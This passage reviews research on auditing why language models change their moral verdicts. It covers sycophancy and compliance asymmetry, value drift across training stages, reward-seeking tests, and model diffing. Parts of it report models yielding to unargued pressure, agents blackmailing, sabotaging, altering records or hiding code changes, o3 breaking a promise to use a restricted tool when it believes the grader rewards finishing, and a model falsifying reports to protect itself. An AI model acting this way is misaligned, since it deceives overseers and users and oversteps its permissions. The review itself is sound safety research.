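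The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons when the note favors the wrong option. The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when the note favors the right one. Their ratio is the compliance asymmetry:

*A* = BCR / HCR

If *A* is well above 1, the model follows good advice more readily than bad advice, and if *A* is close to 1, it follows both about equally. For the moral questions, "correct" means agreement with the labels of ETHICS, a standard collection of moral test items. Kim and Flanigan do not claim that these labels are moral truths.

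| Average over nine models, strongest notes | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial compliance | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Harmful compliance | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Asymmetry *A* (mean of the models' own ratios) | 1.58 | 1.04 |

On factual questions, *A* ranged from 0.75 for one Qwen model to 3.26 for GPT-4o, and tended to rise with a model's ability. On moral questions, it stayed between 0.92 and 1.17 for every model, a result Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness.

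When a note cited experts on a moral question, GPT-4o's harmful compliance rate rose from about 10 percent without written reasoning to 32 percent when the model wrote one or two sentences first, although the prompt told it to ignore irrelevant social noise. In a smaller set of trials with unrestricted reasoning, the rate was 56 percent.

An AI grader then sorted 500 chains of thought from cases where a model had given in to a misleading note. On factual questions, 34.8 percent of the chains reached the correct answer before the model gave the wrong one. On moral questions this happened in only 16 percent, and in 81.6 percent the note had affected the reasoning itself. For example, one model argued that staying up late to help a boss is commonly accepted at work and therefore morally acceptable. If developers copied such reasoning into a revision log, a change caused by a claim about popularity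 would look like the result of an argument.

### When there is no agreed answer

One objection is that yielding may be reasonable, since moral questions often have no agreed answer. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and criticizes the widespread practice of scoring verdicts against a supposed ground truth, because reasonable people hold different moral views. Someone torn between two defensible options might sensibly give some weight to what experts think.

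Kim and Flanigan anticipated part of this objection by repeating the analysis on only the questions where at least seven of the nine models initially gave the same answer, whether or not it matched the label. In this subset, the asymmetry was 0.94 on moral questions and 1.77 on factual ones. They conclude that ambiguous questions alone do not explain the result.

But the labels have a more serious problem. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched them 50.3 percent of the time, which is about chance. Even on the questions where at least seven models agreed, the reported sample sizes imply a match of only 51 percent. It is odd that the models agreed with one another so often but matched the labels only about half the time. They may have shared an irrelevant habit, such as a preference for option A, or something may have gone wrong when the researchers converted the test items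 into two-option questions.

Whatever the cause, the division of first answers into "correct" and "wrong" was nearly random. Both compliance rates measure how often a model gives up its first answer when a note favors the other option. If the questions are split at random, the two rates will be about equal for almost any model, and *A* will be close to 1. The factual questions differ because models tend to be more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. The notes contained no evidence, so a model could be selective only by relying on what it already knew.

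The evidence for directional blindness is therefore weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. Endorsements without any argument reversed more than a third of moral answers, a finding that matters more for an audit and does not depend on the labels. An auditor can accept that deferring to experts is sometimes reasonable and still require the log to record it as deference, because the argument a model writes after deferring is not what changed its verdict.

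### Earlier answers and outside opinions

Models can be both stubborn and easily swayed, depending on what is in their context. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* with factual questions about the latitudes of cities. A model chose between two latitudes and then received advice from a fictional second model. The researchers told the first model how accurate the adviser was, and either showed or hid its first answer.

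The researchers mainly tested Google's Gemma 3 12B, which changed its answer in 32.5 percent of trials when they hid its first answer, but in only 13.1 percent when they showed it. When they replaced the model's correct first answer with a wrong one on an easy task, it usually rejected the wrong answer, so it was not simply copying what it was shown.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared the model's confidence with that of an ideal observer who follows the rules of probability. Suppose a model is 80 percent sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. The ideal observer's new confidence is

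(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

This is a drop of 17 percentage points. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell in response to opposing advice by about 2.6 times as much as it should have, on average. In this example, that would leave its confidence at about 37 percent, and Gemma would switch its answer. Its response to supporting advice was nearly ideal.

No similar calculation is possible for most moral disagreements, because nobody can say that an adviser is right about ethics 70 percent of the time. But both biases could affect a revision loop in which a model reads its own answer beside a critique. Whether the model revises may depend on whether it treats the answer as its own, and on the mere fact that the critique disagrees.

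Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas and found that they were generally more influenced by a view when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgment. Models also moved proportionally further toward views close to their own. On a seven-point scale, they closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap when an argument supported a position at most two points away, but only 7 to 24 percent when the position was at least four points away. In simulated group discussions, the more capable models resisted a majority but gave in to a unanimous group.

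It can be reasonable to demand a stronger argument for a more distant view. But how many people hold a view and who said it first are not part of any argument for it.

Different kinds of pressure also affect different models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models on 240 short moral questions, with a user replying to each model's answer. It compared each conversation with an otherwise identical one that left out the user's remark. Some remarks stated the opposite verdict, and others only challenged the answer. The ranking of models by how often they yielded to an opposite verdict was almost unrelated to their ranking by how often they yielded to a challenge. Claude Opus 5 hardly yielded at all, while GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild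 challenge.

Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts also changed more when its view was less settled. A confident opposing opinion changed them by 25.5 points on average, but by 91.7 points on the ten questions where its own repeated answers were most divided. On questions where all 21 of its earlier answers had agreed, the change was still 17.5 points. An average over easy questions can therefore understate the effect on the dilemmas where a moral revision is most likely.

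### How susceptibility develops in training

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracked this weakness across 741 checkpoints of 30 open models. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same position. In one item, the narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The planted verdict was that this was wrong, and a user then replied fairly confidently that it was acceptable. In other trials, they planted the opposite verdict. A neutral remark served as the control, which was essential because early checkpoints often abandoned the planted verdict without any pressure.

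Huang and Cai found that most of the models already yielded to pressure before fine-tuning, though people often blame sycophancy on preference optimization, a later stage in which many developers train the model on pairs of better and worse answers. An opposing opinion made OLMo-3 7B more likely to abandon its verdict, and this increase in probability grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when data containing instructions entered the mix. Later training increased yielding in some cases and reduced it in others, with a typical change of about 11 points.

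The later training stages had a clearer effect on which questions a model yielded on. Two companies had each built a model from Llama-3.1 8B. On the peanut item, an opposing opinion raised the probability of abandoning the planted verdict from 12 to 94 percent for Hermes-3, but only from 49 to 60 percent for Meta's own version. The checkpoint just before a model's final stage usually predicted its most sensitive items well, while a related model from the same base predicted them much less well. For one large model, 90 percent of the items that its previous checkpoint marked as most sensitive were also among the final model's most sensitive, compared with 50 percent for the related model.

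The study shows when these changes occurred but doesn't isolate their causes, because the training data, methods and duration changed together. If an auditor measures both checkpoints with a prompt that expresses the user's opinion, greater susceptibility to that opinion can look like a moral revision, so the auditor should measure each checkpoint with and without the opinion.

### Repeated self-correction

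In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu and colleagues tested how a revision loop behaves when its instructions push the model in the wrong direction. They asked Zephyr-7B, a small model, to continue passages of text and then revise its output over ten rounds. To track the direction of the revisions, they trained a classifier to recognize toxic language and measured how closely the model's internal activity matched the classifier's pattern for non-toxic text.

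The model's activity settled toward the non-toxic pattern when every round included moral instructions, and toward the toxic pattern when every round included immoral ones. When the researchers inserted immoral instructions only in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activity shifted sharply toward the toxic pattern each time, despite the moral instructions in earlier rounds.

Toxic language is much simpler than a moral dilemma, and the experiment measured internal activity, not verdicts. But an auditor could use the same method on any self-correction loop by rerunning it with instructions that favor the opposite conclusion. If the model settles on that conclusion just as firmly, the instructions explain the result better than anything the model discovered while revising.

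### The facsimile problem

A model that changed its verdicts at all the right moments might still only be imitating people who respond to reasons. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, call this the facsimile problem in a 2026 roadmap in *Nature*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

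According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one co-author works, the roadmap by Haas and colleagues distinguishes moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations). Familiar test questions cannot separate the two, since models have probably read both the questions and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore propose adversarial tests with unfamiliar cases, such as an artificial insemination that produces very strange family relationships.

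They also propose repeating each case in different wordings and formats, and changing details, some of which should affect the verdict and some of which should not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party. A competent model should change its verdict when the party is added, but not when the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) develops this idea by challenging individual steps of a model's argument. Each common form of argument has standard critical questions. For example, if a model argues that an act is wrong because of its consequences, one can ask how likely those consequences are. The method assumes that imitated reasoning will break down under such questions. This is plausible but uncertain, because the training data also contain many replies to objections.

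A reasons audit need not resolve all of this. If a model's verdicts on unfamiliar cases reliably change with the relevant details and not with the others, then the relevant details make the difference, whether or not the model's internal process resembles human reasoning. The facsimile problem still matters for predicting what the model will do in cases unlike any the auditor has tried.

### Testing for argument quality

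Most of these experiments don't directly compare good arguments with bad ones. Huang and Zhang came close. They planted a verdict in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, sometimes with a rationale that the model had written. Under pressure, models gave up the verdict less often when it came with a rationale, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But text of the same length that claimed careful deliberation and contained no argument produced much of the same reduction. The content of the argument had a clear additional effect for only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

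Wang and Koch had an AI judge rate each of their 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity, then adjusted statistically for these ratings and for length and sentiment. The effect of distance remained. This was a sensible check, but the same superficial features may influence both the judge and the models under test.

A better test would vary the quality of an argument and hold everything else fixed. Take the question of whether a parent may secretly read a teenager's messages. A user could give either of these arguments against it:

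- "Teenagers who discover that a parent reads their messages stop confiding, so the parent learns less about real dangers."
- "Teenagers who discover that a parent reads their messages change phones, so the parent learns less about new models."

Both have 19 words, the same structure and the same calm tone, and would come from the same user, but only the first gives a serious reason. Tone needs particular care because *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that expressions of compassion made one model judge unreasonable claims more favorably and another judge them less favorably, while anger lowered models' ratings even of justified claims.

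The test also needs a version with a neutral remark and one in which the user simply recommends a verdict. Invented results might look like this:

| What the user adds | Model disapproves of secret reading |
|---|---|
| A neutral remark | 30% |
| The recommendation alone | 42% |
| The recommendation and the flawed argument | 51% |
| The recommendation and the sound argument | 58% |

The full effect is 28 percentage points. The recommendation accounts for 12 of them, and adding something that sounds like an argument accounts for another 9. The remaining 7 points, a quarter of the total, depend on the argument being good. To detect a 7-point difference reliably, the researchers would need about 800 independent answers to each version, spread over many dilemmas.

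They should also write sound and flawed arguments for the opposite verdict, so that a general drift toward disapproval does not count as success. The test needs no answer key for the dilemmas, but it does need agreement about which arguments are flawed, which is easier to reach if the raters include people on both sides of the question. Raters could score logic and style separately, as the AI judge in *Consistency Is Not Validity* gave separate verdicts on logic and rhetoric. The researchers would keep only pairs that differ in logic and match in style. Obvious flaws make the test too easy, so some should be subtle, such as a true premise that does not support the conclusion.

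Developers could run this test on the checkpoint from before a moral revision, using the argument in the revision log and a flawed version of it. If the original argument moves the old checkpoint to the new verdict and the flawed one does not, the argument could have produced the revision. If both work equally well, something other than the argument's quality is changing the verdict. If neither works, the argument may still have had an effect in training, where it appears thousands of times in many forms.

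## What training experiments show about the causes of moral change

Researchers can study how training changes a model's moral views by altering one part of the training, such as the reward or the mixture of examples, and comparing the resulting models. Every comparison needs at least one more training run, so most of these studies use small models. They also tend to measure values or conduct in general rather than trace particular moral revisions to their reasons. The closest thing to a test of a moral revision loop is the self-judged tournament that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues described in October 2026.

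### A tournament of moral arguments

The researchers expected that a model that argued better would also judge better, so they rewarded good arguments without favoring any verdict. The experiment had five steps:

1. A large model, Gemma 4 31B, searched four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, for conflicts between two duties, and wrote each conflict in logical form. A solver, a program that checks whether statements can all be true together, confirmed that a person could fulfill either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.
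2. The researchers combined each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. This made 780 prompts, each with a framework for the model to argue from.
3. A much smaller model, Gemma 4 4B, wrote eight answers to each prompt.
4. The same small model compared all 28 pairs of answers for quality of argument. It judged every pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the result counted as a tie.
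5. A program turned the comparisons into a score for each answer, which served as the reward.

The scoring assumes that answer *i* beats answer *j* with probability

e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*ᵢ) + ν e^(*s*ⱼ))

where *s* is the strength of an answer and ν is a number above 1 that leaves room for ties. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40 percent of the time and tie the other 20 percent. The program estimated the strengths from the results, deducted a penalty for answers longer than the rest of their group, and compared each answer's final score *r*ᵢ with the average of the other seven:

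*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (sum of the other seven scores) / 7

Training raised the probability of answers with a positive *A*ᵢ and lowered that of the others.

The reward was related to argument quality. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, the small judge picked the same argument in both orders about two-thirds of the time, and in those cases it agreed with human raters on 78.5 percent of pairs. Agreement was near chance where the raters were almost evenly split and reached 93.3 percent where their preference was strongest.

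After two passes through the dilemmas, the researchers gave the model moral tests that it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story (moral sycophancy) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
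| Model identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but its judgment did not improve. A model that always chose the shorter option would never change its verdict when the options swapped places, even though its verdicts would have nothing to do with morality. The sycophancy test is more demanding because it presents a conflict from both sides, and a model fails if it tells each party they are right. The trained model still failed in 44 percent of cases.

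Accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points on the fables, the only one of these tests with a clear answer key (95 percent interval 1.5 to 4.8). The size of the rise in accepted framing is less certain because the tested model graded its own answers. With a larger model as judge, the rise was 4.3 points, but the two judges agreed only weakly on which answers were at fault.

The model also became more consistent without any training. Four arbitrary examples in the prompt reduced the reversals from 14.3 to 4.3 percent, and four chosen carefully reduced them to 2.1 percent. The chosen examples also lowered sycophancy to 26.8 percent, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of cases. Since arbitrary examples improved consistency more than training on moral arguments did, a gain in consistency is weak evidence that a model has learned to weigh arguments.

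### What the reward changed

Training most clearly changed the model's style. In its first pass through the dilemmas, the model often justified its claims with "because" and qualified them with "though" or "even if." In the second pass, it used these words less and more often derived obligations with "must" and "should." Words like "must" and "should" became more frequent by about one standard deviation, or about a quarter of one after adjusting for longer answers. "May" and "might" also became more frequent, so the model was not simply more dogmatic.

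This new style was much the same under all five frameworks. Kantian vocabulary even fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand in answers to Kantian prompts. The model seems to have learned a way of giving verdicts rather than a particular moral doctrine.

To connect the style to the reward, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured whether answers with more of a given feature scored higher than other answers to the same prompt. Half of the features that changed in every training run had a significant link to the reward, and 82 percent of these changed in the direction associated with higher reward. An auditor who suspects an optimization artifact could look for the same pattern. But the pattern is a correlation, and "must" may have scored well because it tended to appear in better arguments. Consistent with this, the judge's overall preference followed its separate verdicts on dialectic (roughly,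 how well an argument deals with the other side) most closely, then those on logic, then those on rhetoric. But all of these verdicts came from the same small judge, so they can't show that the better-scoring arguments really were better.

Two further runs each changed one feature of the design. The first used dilemmas invented by a model instead of dilemmas from novels. The style changed nearly as much as in the main run, so the novels were not the cause. The second applied the reward to the chain of thought as well as the visible answers, and the style changed less. The main run had applied the reward only to the visible answers, to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good. Both variants kept the gains in consistency but were more sycophantic than the main run, by 4.6 and 3.7 percentage points.

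Shielding the chain of thought had a drawback. In the main run, the chain of thought shrank from 392 to 265 words while the answers grew from 780 to 1,078, and the two shared less wording. This would make it harder for an auditor to connect the reasoning to the answer, though it doesn't prove that the reasoning became less faithful.

The researchers used one small model and ran each version of the experiment only once, so their intervals don't include variation between training runs. They also didn't train against an independent judge, so the new style may come from self-judging or from rewards for argument quality in general. The judge shared the model's weights, so it changed as the model trained. By the end, its preference between two human-written arguments depended on their order in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent.

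De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a model under pressure to reach a verdict takes the most readily available premise, which is usually the user's. If they are right, this would be a serious problem for a revision loop, because the model would produce a valid argument from whatever it was told, and a log entry could list that premise as the reason for the new verdict.

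The experiment shows how a reward for arguments can change a model's general habits of judgment. The researchers compared averages across tests and did not follow the model's view of one question, so the results do not explain any single moral revision.

### When stances change during training

To follow views on particular topics, Bhatia and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout training and put 550 questions to each, 50 on every one of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. A model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. Their two main measures are

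drift magnitude = probability of a stance at the end − probability at the start

drift time = steps until the stance is close to its peak or low point / total steps

"Close" means within the 95 percent confidence interval of the stance's most extreme value. If support for a policy rises from 40 to 62 percent over 10,000 training steps and comes close to its peak at step 900, the drift magnitude is 0.22 and the drift time is 0.09.

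If an argument for the policy first appeared in the training data at step 3,000, it could not have caused most of this change. Drift time is not very informative when the stance changes only slightly, because the stance may be within the margin of its extreme value from the beginning.

Most of the large changes came early in the first stage, when the researchers fine-tuned the models on example answers. The direction of the changes depended on the dataset. One Llama model became far more neutral on immigration (magnitude 0.38, drift time 0.09) after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. After training on Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks and answers, the same model's support for immigration rose by 0.15, and it hardly became more neutral. Both shifts matched the most common stance in each dataset. On the topics in the study, 72.3 percent of the sampled WildChat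 examples were neutral, and 67 percent of those from Alpaca were supportive.

Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach values. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers and often declined to take sides. A model trained on these conversations would have picked up that caution without being shown any argument for neutrality on immigration.

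The second stage was preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues report that it caused "minimal to no value drift" with two popular datasets. This is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13, but not for every topic. With one algorithm, SimPO, support rose by 0.18 on immigration and by 0.27 on climate change. The immigration rise is larger than the one they attribute to Alpaca. The first stage may still matter more, but an audit should cover both.

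They think the second stage usually has small effects because the better and worse answers in standard datasets tend to take the same side and differ in tone or length. To test this, they had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They labeled the supportive answer "better" in one version of the data and the opposing answer "better" in the other.

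When the supportive answers had this label, the effect on the Llama model's support for immigration depended heavily on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | Change in support |
|---|---|
| PPO, which penalized departures from the starting model | 0.00 |
| SimPO, which loses force once the better answer is sufficiently more likely | +0.15 |
| DPO, which raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one | +0.53 |

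The data were identical in all three cases, so a revision log that described only the data would omit a major cause. When Bhatia and colleagues reversed the labels, DPO moved the model partway toward opposition. Both versions used the same training texts, which included arguments on each side, so the content of the arguments cannot explain which direction the model moved.

The researchers assigned the labels without regard to soundness, and the model had no other source for them, so the labels did not indicate which argument was sound. An auditor could reverse the labels in any preference data in the same way. If a model adopts either conclusion equally readily, the labels explain its view better than the arguments do.

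### Majorities in the training data

The number of examples on each side also matters. In the survey experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu and colleagues built eleven training sets from questions that divided two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. The share of examples matching the first group rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions on which a trained model gives the usual answer of each group, its agreement with the first group is

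agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

The researchers compare this with *p*, the first group's share of the training examples:

amplification = agreement − *p*, if *p* is above 0.5

amplification = *p* − agreement, if *p* is below 0.5

In an invented case, 70 percent of the training examples favor the first group. After training, the model gives the first group's answer to 81 of 100 questions, the second group's to 9, and some other answer to 10. Excluding those 10, its agreement with the first group is 81/90 = 0.9, so the amplification is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

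Part of this amplification could come from how it was measured. A model that learned the proportions exactly and always gave its most likely answer would turn 70 percent into 100 percent. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities, and the amplification remained. It also remained when they changed the random seeds and prompt formats, and when they mixed general tasks into the data.

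On questions that the training had covered in different words, the average amplification was between 0.06 and 0.14, depending on the model and the pair of groups. On other questions, the models still leaned toward the majority, but less than the data did, so amplification was mostly negative. An auditor who found a large change on the trained questions and a small one elsewhere would have some reason to suspect an imbalance in the training examples, but a good argument about a narrow subject could produce the same pattern.

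Models that reasoned before answering followed the proportions in the data more closely, with much less amplification. This improves accuracy, but it does not make the models responsive to reasons. Their agreement with a group still rose steadily with that group's share of the examples. If the reasoning had led them to the better-supported answer, the share should have mattered less.

The order of the training stages also affected amplification. After an initial round of fine-tuning, the researchers applied DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), or both. Amplification was weakest when DPO came before GRPO, and much stronger in the reverse order. The researchers suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that nearly all its sampled answers agree, which leaves GRPO few differences to reward.

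### Hidden histories

Two models can give the same answers and still differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues trained some models to be roughly neutral between Democrats and Republicans from the start. They trained others to have a clear partisan leaning first, then trained them to be neutral. They then told each model to ignore earlier instructions and choose the answer of the group it agreed with slightly less.

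When training had two stages, models that were neutral throughout switched 58 percent of the relevant answers. Models that started out Republican switched 7 percent and those that started out Democratic switched 5 percent, although all were about equally neutral by then. A log of only the earlier and later views would not show this difference. The difference also makes it harder to use stability as evidence of good reasons, since a model may keep its answers because of a leaning it no longer displays.

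Removing a view can be just as hard to interpret. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning on roughly balanced examples removed an existing partisan leaning, however strong it was. DPO on a balanced set left the leaning almost unchanged. Whether a moral revision survives retraining on balanced data may therefore depend on the training method and have little to do with the strength of the case for it.

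The most awkward result for an audit is that training data without any moral content can pass one model's leaning to another. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings each answer 5,000 questions from a standard collection, such as school mathematics problems, then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tested, the smaller models picked up some of the leaning of the model that had written their training data, even when the two models came from different developers.

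A model with a political opinion could pass it on through training data about any subject, even solutions to arithmetic problems. An auditor who read those solutions would find no argument or imbalance, and might conclude that they could not have changed the trained model's views. The log should therefore identify the model that wrote the data, even when the data look neutral. The filler text in a placebo run needs the same care, since a model with the new view could have written it.

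### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence that reasons in the training data make a difference. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of resisting temptation, in scenarios much like their tests of blackmail and sabotage. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

They then had the model write new examples under added instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about its uncertainty, and again kept only examples of good conduct. The model now tended to explain why the act would be wrong, whereas in the earlier set it had often ignored the temptation without comment. Training on the best of these sets reduced misconduct to about 3 percent. The researchers got similar results when they repeated part of the comparison with 8,000 examples in each set, so the amount of data does not explain the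 difference.

The model behaved well in both sets, which differed mainly in what it wrote about its choice. This comes much closer to testing reasons than comparing good conduct with bad would. But the added instructions also encouraged deference to human decisions and a more open tone, and the researchers did not compare sound explanations with poor ones in the same style. The models did not use a separate chain of thought, so the explanations were part of the visible text.

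The model's context during training also seems to matter. Misconduct decreased even more when an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve one's goals came before the training examples of very good conduct. The instruction contains no argument for good conduct, but it may teach the model to behave well even when encouraged not to.

Training on material quite unlike the tests also improved the model's conduct. Three million tokens of the team's rewritten advice to users with ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct about as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios, which had some 85 million. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behavior. Training on test-like scenarios had improved scores on the tests but not behavior on separate audits.

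One would expect this transfer if the model had learned principles, because blackmail is wrong whether Claude or a user is tempted to commit it. A habit tied to one kind of scenario would carry over less easily.

But a change in the model's general character would carry over too. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in a test had a different name, which suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to the character called Claude. They also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories did not discuss blackmail. Some stories narrated a character's reasons for acting well, and some showed healthy ways of handling difficult conversations. The researchers don't know which features of the stories were necessary.

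An auditor could test whether a model has learned a principle or changed in character by checking which cases the change affects. Suppose a model has learned that promises bind because other people rely on them. It should become more lenient about a promise that everyone has forgotten, and perhaps about keeping a secret that no longer matters to anyone, but stay strict when a friend is still counting on the promise. A model that had become more easygoing would be more lenient in all of these cases.

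In the Google DeepMind tournament, by contrast, rewarding good arguments did not improve judgment. The experiments differ in many ways, including model size. One probably important difference is that Kutasov and colleagues rewrote the training answers to fit a written standard of good conduct, while the tournament's judge assessed how well a model argued and had no standard for which conclusion it should reach. Reasons may help a model apply a standard to new situations even if arguing well does not help it find the right standard.

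In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that the effects of alignment training often fail to generalize well. Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in a narrow range of contexts. After reporting progress on blackmail, Anthropic published case studies in which AI agents in simulated workplaces behaved harmfully in other ways, altering records or hiding a code change.

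These findings are consistent with the earlier ones, because explanations can transfer better than bare examples and still not transfer far enough. The results support looking for reasons in the training data during an audit, but not assuming that a model will apply a reason everywhere it is relevant.

### Does the verdict follow the grader?

A model may also change its verdict because it has learned what its grader, the process that scores its answers, is likely to reward. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that aims for high scores will then behave the same way as one that shares the developers' aims.

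Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treat the grader's preference as an established fact. Stating the preference in the prompt is unreliable, because the model may not believe it or may recognize a test. The documents describe what the grader rewards but not how any model responds, so that the model cannot just copy the response.

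A model's response to a single new belief turned out to be hard to interpret. Suppose the documents state that the grader rewards a certain style of code, and the model adopts that style. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users also like the style. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model read that a fictional EU law required one style, it concluded that the leadership must agree with the law and adopted the style.

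To avoid this problem, the researchers train two copies of the model on opposite beliefs. In one copy the grader prefers some behavior *f* and another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. In the other copy the preferences are the other way around. The measure is

gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* − rate of *f* when the other authority prefers *f*

If the model ignores both parties or gives them equal weight, the gap should be near zero. A large positive gap means its behavior follows the grader.

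The experiment most relevant to ethics used two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, both from before any safety training. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
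| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended mostly on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It already broke the promise close to 87 percent of the time before training on any documents, so nearly all of the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

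The team checked the method on three models whose aims they knew, having trained one to please the user, one the grader and one the developer. On short programming tasks, the largest gaps for each model favored the party that model was trained to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, reports that the honesty result also held in a second scenario, where the model could avoid harm to itself by falsifying reports.

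Højmark and colleagues note that the approach should work for dispositions other than reward-seeking, and a reasons audit could borrow it. Suppose a model has come to disapprove of parents who secretly read a teenager's messages. An auditor makes two copies of the checkpoint from before the revision and two of the one from after it, and trains them on opposite beliefs about what the grader and the developer prefer. Invented results might be:

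| Checkpoint | Disapproves if the grader prefers disapproval | Disapproves if the developer prefers disapproval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 34% | 28% | 6 points |
| After the revision | 81% | 43% | 38 points |

The new verdict would then depend heavily on what the model thinks the grader wants, whatever argument it gives about trust. A small gap at both checkpoints would count against this explanation but would not rule out others. A surplus of examples, or training data from a model with a certain leaning, can change the trained model's view even if it has no belief about a grader.

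The same technique could test a premise of the stated argument. One copy would learn from the documents that teenagers confide less in parents who secretly read their messages, and the other would learn that they confide just as much. If both copies disapprove equally, the model's view does not rest on that premise. The documents would have to contain only facts, because moral comment might change the verdict directly.

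These tests have practical limits. The models did not always recall their new beliefs during a task, so a small gap may mean only that the model failed to use what it had learned. Højmark and colleagues also restrict their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, mostly programming. A model may focus closely on its grader when it writes code but very little when a parent asks for advice, so an auditor would have to run the test on moral questions before relying on it.

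## Comparing a model's internals before and after a revision

The tests described so far change a model's input or its training and then examine its answers. An auditor with access to the weights can also examine the computation that produces those answers. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Unlike the weights, the activations depend on the text.

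Model diffing is the comparison of two models' internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) likens it to how software developers review the changes between two versions of a program instead of rereading all the code.

### Why the revised model is not enough

Suppose a model used to approve of parents secretly reading a teenager's messages but now disapproves, and an auditor finds privacy-related activity in its layers. That activity explains the revision only if it is new or has a new effect. It may have been just as strong a month earlier, when the model still approved.

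Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on bad medical advice and used a standard method to score how much each word of a prompt contributed to the response. In the fine-tuned model, "headache" had the highest score, but the score for "mild," which plays down the symptom, had increased most compared with the original model.

An auditor who inspects only the later model is especially likely to miss what training weakened. The researchers also broke the activations down into interpretable components and listed the 20 that had changed most. Eight had become less active, and none of these was among the 20 most active components of the fine-tuned model. A moral revision could also result from something weakening, for instance if a model stopped giving weight to a consideration that had kept it from changing its verdict.

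### What a comparative explanation requires

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose a framework called comparative explainable AI, in which the thing to explain is the change itself. It starts with a measure of behavior *B* and a threshold ε. A shift has occurred if

|*B*(later model) − *B*(earlier model)| > ε

The explanation must then draw on both models and on the intervention between them, such as a round of fine-tuning. The framework sets ten requirements in four groups:

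| Group | Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Aligned measurement | The same prompts, settings and measures for both models |
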